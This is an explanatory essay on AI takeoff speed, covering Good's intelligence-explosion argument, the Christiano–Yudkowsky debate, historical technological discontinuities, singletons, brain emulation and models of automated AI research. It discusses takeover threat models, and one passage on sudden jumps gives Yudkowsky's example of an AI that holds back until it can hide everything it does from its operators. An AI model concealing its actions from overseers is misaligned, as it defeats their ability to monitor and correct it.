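# Fast and slow AI takeoff, singletons and whole-brain emulation

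## What takeoff, singleton and emulation mean

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Writers usually call the latter superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about how long the transition would take and who would hold power at the end of it. Their debate often involves singletons and whole-brain emulations. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would.

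### Good's argument

Most versions of the idea descend from a few sentences by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mainly concerned with how brains work and how a machine might imitate them, but the paper also contains a short argument that fits into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
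2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. (This is the disputed step.)
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Few people dispute the steps before the explosion, since the machine's ability to design machines is more or less part of its definition. The weak step is from "can design better machines" to "explosion", because Good's premises do not fix how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better still, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better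 than the first.

A feedback loop can also exist but be too weak to matter. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses Google as an example. If Google makes web search 10% faster, its own staff save time too, but they spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The same guide reconstructs Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff in ten steps and describes one assumption as the most controversial: either growth becomes explosive while people are still doing most of the work, or the AI soon reaches the point where it drives most of its own improvement.

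*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, states that progress keeps accelerating if doubling the inputs to the feedback loop more than doubles its output. Otherwise, AI progress speeds up once, when machines take over the research, and may then slow down again.

Good's earlier version had more caveats. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than ever before. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor's note at the end of the essay added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good machine would need a very long time to make progress on them.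 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Measuring the speed

The five steps contain no clock. Bostrom supplied one in *Superintelligence*, asking how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists the three answers Bostrom distinguished:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days;
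- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. The speed matters because it limits what anyone could do in response. A legislature could act during a takeoff that lasted decades, and perhaps during one that lasted a couple of years, but not during one that lasted a weekend.

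The length of a takeoff is hard to measure because its start and end points are unclear. AI systems reach human level at different tasks at different times, and "superintelligence" covers a very wide range of abilities. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, calls both "human level" and "superintelligence" slippery terms and prefers to measure takeoff by what happens in the outside world.

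Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), had proposed a measure of that kind in 2018. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which works out at a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period of growth at six or seven times the current rate.

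AI Impacts, a group that collects historical evidence bearing on AI forecasts, checked whether a fast takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented. It searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. An earlier doubling, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, probably also qualifies, though the records for it are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not meet the condition, so a fast takeoff by Christiano's test would be more unusual, economically, than the Industrial Revolution was.

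A takeoff can count as "slow" by this test and still be over in a few years. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. People produce 100 units a year at first, and their output grows 3% a year. AI starts at 1.35 units, and its output triples every year. After four years people produce about 113 and AI about 109, so the total has more than doubled, from 101 to 222. In the fifth year AI output reaches 328 and the total reaches 444, the first one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to about 74% in five years.

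The model behind these calculations comes from a reply to the blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. In the model, AI output that triples every year is close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If it quadrupled every year, the AI economy would be too small in the preceding years to produce a four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. The reply adds that takeoff in a real economy would probably be slower than in the model, partly because people and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, and partly because building new computers takes time.

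The post itself raises an objection to the test that seems fair. AI might improve steadily for years but have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. The takeoff would then count as fast under Christiano's definition, even though the technology had advanced gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for many years the best-known proponent of very rapid takeoff, expects an extreme case of this. In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicted that world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep useful AI out of the economy until some system was capable enough to go around them. On this view, output figures would give little warning.

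Cotra instead looks at physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. If AI automated all the intellectual work in those fields, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, would each calendar year bring? On the fast view, the answer soon reaches centuries. On the slow view, AI has to automate physical work as well before the loop takes hold, so progress speeds up more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect neither, and think automated science would make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

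### Four questions behind one word

People use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to answer at least four different questions, and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up.

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on where you start and stop the clock. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, started well before human level, when AI could do 20% of all human jobs weighted by their economic value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that his model forecast about three years from there to AI that could do every job, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. If the clock started at the 100% mark instead, the same forecast would be a takeoff of less than a year.

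Whether takeoff includes a jump is a separate question from how fast it is. A jump, or discontinuity, takes AI far above what the earlier trend predicted. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes this from progress that is merely very fast, where a single trend steepens without breaking. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on its face is much higher than the points a millimetre away. A jump could also be part of a slow takeoff, if a single discovery lifted AI abruptly above its trend and decades of little further progress followed.

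Takeoff scenarios also differ in where the progress happens. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI rewrites its own algorithms and leaves everyone else behind. Christiano expects many developers and much of the economy to speed up together. But a smooth takeoff need not be widely shared. Cotra points out that a country only six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if those months were worth centuries of progress in weapons, and this argument does not require a sudden jump.

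The last variable is the date at which takeoff starts, which forecasters discuss as "timelines". A person can expect human-level AI very soon, followed by a long, uneventful period, and Cotra thinks this combination is now common among those who worry little about AI. The word "slow" adds to the confusion. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says its author long understood "slow takeoff" as one that took more calendar time, when its proponents mostly meant a smooth one. A smooth takeoff could even arrive sooner. If moderately capable AI speeds up research, human-level AI comes earlier, other things being equal, than it would if AI were no help until the last moment. Yudkowsky objects that other things are not equal, and that people who expect a smooth takeoff usually also expect the big effects to be further from today.

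The four answers affect one another, but none determines the rest. For example, someone could forecast without contradiction a takeoff that starts in 2030, lasts three years, contains no jump and leaves one company in charge.

### Singletons and emulations

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have converged on the same values, or in which everyone enforces one moral code on everyone else. A singleton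 may contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain after takeoff.

Whole-brain emulation, often called uploading, is a different route to machine intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain in great detail, interpret the images to recover its structure, and run the resulting model on a computer. An emulation need not be superintelligent, since a faithful one would start out about as intelligent as the person whose brain it copied. But it would be software, so its owners could copy it, edit it and run it on more hardware. Bostrom expected progress to become easier after the first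 human-level emulations, because engineers could then improve them mainly by changing software instead of by laborious scanning, though he expected diminishing returns eventually.

Forecasters came to discuss singletons and whole-brain emulation together because each could either lead to a rapid transition or result from one. Emulations might start the takeoff, and the economist Robin Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded brains. They might also result from it, and Cotra lists whole-brain emulation among the technologies that a superhuman AI could, on the fast view, deliver within months or less. A singleton is more obviously a result. If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, it could use that lead to stop others from catching up. But a singleton could also form by treaty before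 any takeoff and then decide how the takeoff went. A "transcending upload", Bostrom's term for a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, would combine the two ideas if it took control of the world. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so emulation now looks a less likely starting point than when Hanson and Bostrom first wrote about it.

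### Who has argued about it

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back before Good to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Good added a mechanism and also had a kind of singleton in mind. His 1962 essay recommends that there eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control. It supposes that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge.

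The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's passage three decades later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, helped make "singularity" the usual word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge also gave the debate the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describe a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, perhaps with its exact beginning and end still debated.

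In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff before thousands of blog readers. Hanson argued for a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky for one lasting somewhere between hours and a few years. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the question to a much wider public. Christiano's 2018 essay then shifted the debate. He accepted that AI research done by AI would lead to runaway growth, and disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how much the world would already have changed by then. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

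Davidson's 2023 model used explicit estimates of computing power and automation in place of much of the argument by analogy. Forethought's 2025 essay split Good's single loop into three, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, so an explosion driven by software alone could be far more sudden than one that required new factories.

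## A sudden jump or a gradual approach

Forecasters often disagree about the few years before superintelligence, even when they agree about what it could do. Some expect weaker AI to have transformed the economy already, so everyone would see it coming. Others expect a fairly ordinary world in which one project abruptly builds something far more capable than everything else. As Astral Codex Ten points out, only a gradual approach would let people try out safety techniques on slightly weaker systems first.

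### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he reckons that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and less than a tenth of the effect on the world. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains for jobs such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. It never selected anyone for nuclear engineering.
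2. Those brains turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering anyway.
3. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the step from a chimpanzee-like brain to a human one must have been a fairly small change of design.
4. So there are small changes of design that open up a vast range of abilities together, and AI developers could stumble on one.

Astral Codex Ten compares the pace of AI progress with the evolution of human intelligence. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. That second step took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten describes this comparison as forced.

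Yudkowsky also thinks powerful AI may depend on some idea that makes everything else work. The Wright brothers' early prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the Flyer. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A smooth change in the design of a nuclear reactor can also have an abrupt effect. If each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds, but at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor.

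Thresholds in an AI's circumstances could also make its behaviour change suddenly, even if its ability grows smoothly. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything no longer holds back.

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson's case against a sudden jump goes back to his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is the debaters' slang for an AI improving itself abruptly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

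The nearest real case that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. By 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that used them this way. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand astonished professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

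Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins help with the next one. It shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share standards, or when firms buy inputs from one another and so share the gains. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson could not see why AI systems would have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

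Hanson applies the same view to intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and that several modest improvements to the brain gave people language and culture. If that is right, the third step of the evolution argument fails, because there was no single small change to find.

Modern language models are evidence against part of Hanson's view. Hanson had some sympathy for Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering knowledge piece by piece, on the theory that content matters more than architecture. Language models did need an enormous amount of content, but they learned it from text by one general method, and the same model can translate, write programs and discuss law. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, refuted Hanson on this point. Hanson did better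 on the economics, since large companies built the leading models with similar methods, copied one another quickly, and drew on a stock of writing that no small team could have produced.

### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that intelligence is a collection of tools. He argues that doing something slightly badly is easier than doing it well, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version would itself transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the stronger one.

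On this argument, investors' pursuit of profit makes the approach gradual. If some sum would buy an AI capable of taking over the world, half that sum would probably have bought a less powerful but still world-changing one six months earlier, and investors would have wanted those six months of profits. The argument also applies to self-improvement. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if a system could improve itself to dominance in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have become dominant first. AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are, rather than when it is a million times faster.

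Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse version but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. A project with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may achieve very little. Christiano agrees that jumps happen in fields where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was far better than earlier programs, which he attributes to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers. He expects no similar jump once companies have invested trillions of dollars in the relevant technology. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

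Apart from I. J. Good's argument, Yudkowsky's best reply is that Christiano's argument about profits assumes investors know where to look. The world spent heavily on travelling machines before 1903, but not on what the Wright brothers were doing. Armies spent heavily on weapons before anyone built an atomic pile. Investors might likewise put a trillion dollars into AI and still overlook an important approach. Yudkowsky does not rule out heavy investment in the right approaches all the way to superintelligence, but he wants a reason to expect it. That seems fair to me, and Christiano's argument does not provide one, because nobody can invest early in an approach they have not noticed.

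### Was evolution even trying?

Christiano admits that the chimpanzees are awkward for his view. He replies that natural selection favored survival and reproduction in their surroundings, not skill at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better inventors could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies care about usefulness from the start, so they are unlikely to leave such easy gains unused.

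Christiano adds that the availability of this explanation limits how much the human case can prove. Suppose one theory says that intelligence comes in jumps, and predicts the human leap with certainty. A rival theory says that intelligence improves smoothly when something selects for it, but gives a 50% chance that natural selection would fail to select for it for ages and then produce a leap by accident. Seeing the leap can then at most double the odds on the first theory, so somebody who started at 30% should end no higher than about 46%. Yudkowsky objects that theories which explain away an inconvenient fact often deserve a low prior probability, and a lower prior would allow a larger update.

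A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* identifies a weak point in the reply. Simple, powerful changes probably did exist, and the question is whether human engineers would miss them too. Engineers search deliberately, which natural selection does not, and a tenfold improvement in a product would be hard to overlook. But AI training also produces abilities that engineers didn't aim for. Developers trained the early GPT models to predict the next word, and the models gained abilities such as translation as by-products. Yudkowsky remarks that many things seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

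Christiano's reply weakens the chimpanzee analogy without showing that AI will improve smoothly. Scott Alexander reached roughly the same verdict on Astral Codex Ten, concluding that nobody should put much weight on the analogy. Yudkowsky can still argue that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a design with enormous reach that differed little from one without it.

### How often technologies jump

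Both men cite inventions that support their own view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) instead tried to count how often sudden jumps occur. The researchers asked for suggestions, searched for inventions with a reputation for suddenness, and chose measures for which they could find historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

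They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the invention arrived 95 years ahead of the trend. A jump of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

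They found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because some events broke several records at once.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
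| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
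| 1987 | Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The base rate depends on how you count. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump at some point in the period studied. The average rate was one such jump per trend every thousand years, but that average includes long stretches of ancient history, and nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987. If all 38 trends had run through those years, the rate would be about 0.2% a year, or roughly 4% over two decades.

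Even this figure may be too high for an ordinary technology, since the researchers went looking for jumps. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of them also points out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so the share of categories with a jump somewhere exaggerates the chance for any one technology. But AI has many abilities that could jump, and a forecaster might care about several of them.

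The size of a jump also depends on the curve that came before. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. Naval ships had actually been growing on a curve that steepened towards infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. (Infinitely large ships did not follow. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.)

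The pattern of jumps gives Christiano's view some support. Most were in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, rather than in how well it did its main job. The 16 trends for product features averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked a product's main performance had a large jump. The first transatlantic telegraph was much faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for messages over about 1,400 words. These results fit the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. However, six trends is a small sample, and a jump in one feature can be decisive. AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives from nuclear weapons, yet a single bomb destroyed much of Hiroshima.

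Yudkowsky could cite the cases in which gradual progress caused a jump once it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further from 1903, but none could affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, and the record jumped to around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that somebody watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump from missiles. Jumps also tended to come with further fast progress. Of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

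The AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered just two years.

### What each side predicted

In 2021 Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries, that investment would rise quickly, and that poor coding assistants would be replaced by slightly less poor ones. He said Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, was still not useful. He guessed that its value would quickly reach something less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers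 everywhere adopted it. Christiano complained that a view compatible with every outcome should not get credit when one of them happens.

By late 2026, AI development broadly resembles Christiano's picture. People use AI widely, companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it, and no system is superintelligent. Ability has risen unevenly, with programming and mathematics far ahead of most physical work. But Christiano underestimated the pace. Income from coding tools has grown much faster than five annual doublings, which would have taken it from $10 million to $320 million. He also expected the chip designer Nvidia to lose ground to other companies exposed to AI as competitors eroded its markup, but Nvidia's shares rose several times over by 2025.

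The two men agreed on only one clear bet, which Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

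This was a small win for Yudkowsky. He had given the outcome a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky's view by only two to one. Christiano had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) was even more dismissive, arguing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. That assessment was soon out of date, and by late 2026 AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics. But AI had reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, so progress was very fast and still had visible steps.

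Yudkowsky's central prediction is untested because it concerns what happens at the very end. Christiano's boldest prediction is also unresolved. He thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and it has not done so yet.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like a brain, thinks that people have drawn the wrong lesson from this record. In 2025 he argued that large language models will not scale to superintelligence, so their fairly smooth progress is weak evidence about the kind of AI that will. He expects that kind to learn more like the human brain and to need much less computing power. A small group could develop it, perhaps as a "brain in a box in a basement". Once it did anything impressive that earlier AI could not do, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years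 of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* estimates millions.

Byrnes expects this to take so little work because he thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple core method. Eight billion people have brains built on roughly the same plan, and any of them who wants to learn industrial design can work out how. He also responds to Christiano's point about a slightly worse version. He argues that language models became useful early because they turn human text directly into their own behaviour, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding with much less copying. Weak versions would therefore be worse than language models at everything, and nobody would have much reason to buy them. Most of the work would be done before anyone noticed the new approach.

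Critics doubt the last few steps. They argue that an early version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts. Somebody with a huge data centre could then use it to automate much of AI research well before anyone could train a superintelligence in a basement. Developers might also combine it with language models, making its effect on AI progress more continuous with existing trends. But Byrnes thinks forcing a brain-like learner to imitate would hinder it, just as reflexively repeating whatever others said would hinder a person.

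Natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful, so people who doubt a sudden jump infer that the brain contains many separately useful inventions, which developers could exploit one at a time. One reply compares the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a long series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies its pieces in the wrong order may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

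Byrnes admits that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also offers an imperfect analogy in which language models correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. But those older programs were already fairly good at Go. If the analogy holds, language models will be doing a substantial share of human work before the jump to brain-like AI.

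## When AI research speeds itself up

AI progress could become extremely fast without any jump if AI took over the research that improves it. Forecasters use a model of research from growth economics to work out whether progress would then keep accelerating, and the answer depends mostly on one number, r.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simpler version of the idea:

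speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that developers or the system itself put into making it more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how the two terms change. Bostrom expected effort to rise when human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster once most of the improvement came from the AI itself.

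He also thought recalcitrance might be low, partly because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet or move to far more hardware. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would exploit both advantages long before AI reached human level, as they later did with language models.

If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, a case Benthall (2017) considers in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each year. Benthall finds such a rise plausible because a system would make the easiest improvements first.

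Benthall goes on to argue that an explosion is very unlikely. He treats an intelligent system as a machine for making predictions, which can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. But accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, a system cannot improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, and new data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but they matter only if AI is close to them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so there was evidently a lot of room for better software on existing hardware.

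Bostrom did not expect recalcitrance to stay constant forever. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic, quotes Bostrom's remark that the equations were "intended for illustration only". In one illustration, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, though he notes that physical limits would intervene before then. The larger problem is that none of the ratio's terms has a unit, so nobody can measure them.

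### A model with measurable parts

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that forecasters now apply to AI software:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the quality of the software. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computing power, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant.
- **R** is research effort, or roughly the number of researchers at work.
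- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they repeat one another's work or cannot divide it up.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

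There is good evidence that β is above zero. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. So far people have supplied most of this effort, and better software does not produce more people. Full automation would change that:

1. A fixed stock of chips runs a certain number of AI researchers.
2. Those researchers find improvements that let an AI do the same work with half the computing power, so A doubles.
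3. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next doubling, which is harder to find.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce might be at the start. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

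This assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than current systems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such AI might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would initially do the work of a few thousand people.

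R now rises in proportion to A, whatever the starting number. Substituting A for R in the equation makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually write the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

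Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single researcher needs two months. After that doubling, there are two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing.

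Good's conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that r would be above 1 and stay there for a while. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's argument as an example of treating full automation as sufficient, when in their models diminishing returns can prevent the explosion. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration".)

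The test r > 1 is right only if research effort grows in proportion to software quality. This is true when better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI. But a company might use better training methods to produce a cleverer AI, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. If a 1% rise in software quality added only 0.5% to effective research effort, r would have to exceed 2. If it added 2%, an r above 0.5 would be enough. Chan and colleagues call the one-for-one assumption "potentially questionable". They also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would add more to research effort than the assumption allows.

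### How much difference r makes

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times better, and the time they take depends heavily on r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 87% | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
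| 0.8 | 119% | 29 months | 148 months |

A fairly small difference in r separates three years from twelve. When r is 1.25, the equation also implies that doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. The equation must stop applying before then, because real software cannot become infinitely good. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, and chips can only run so fast.

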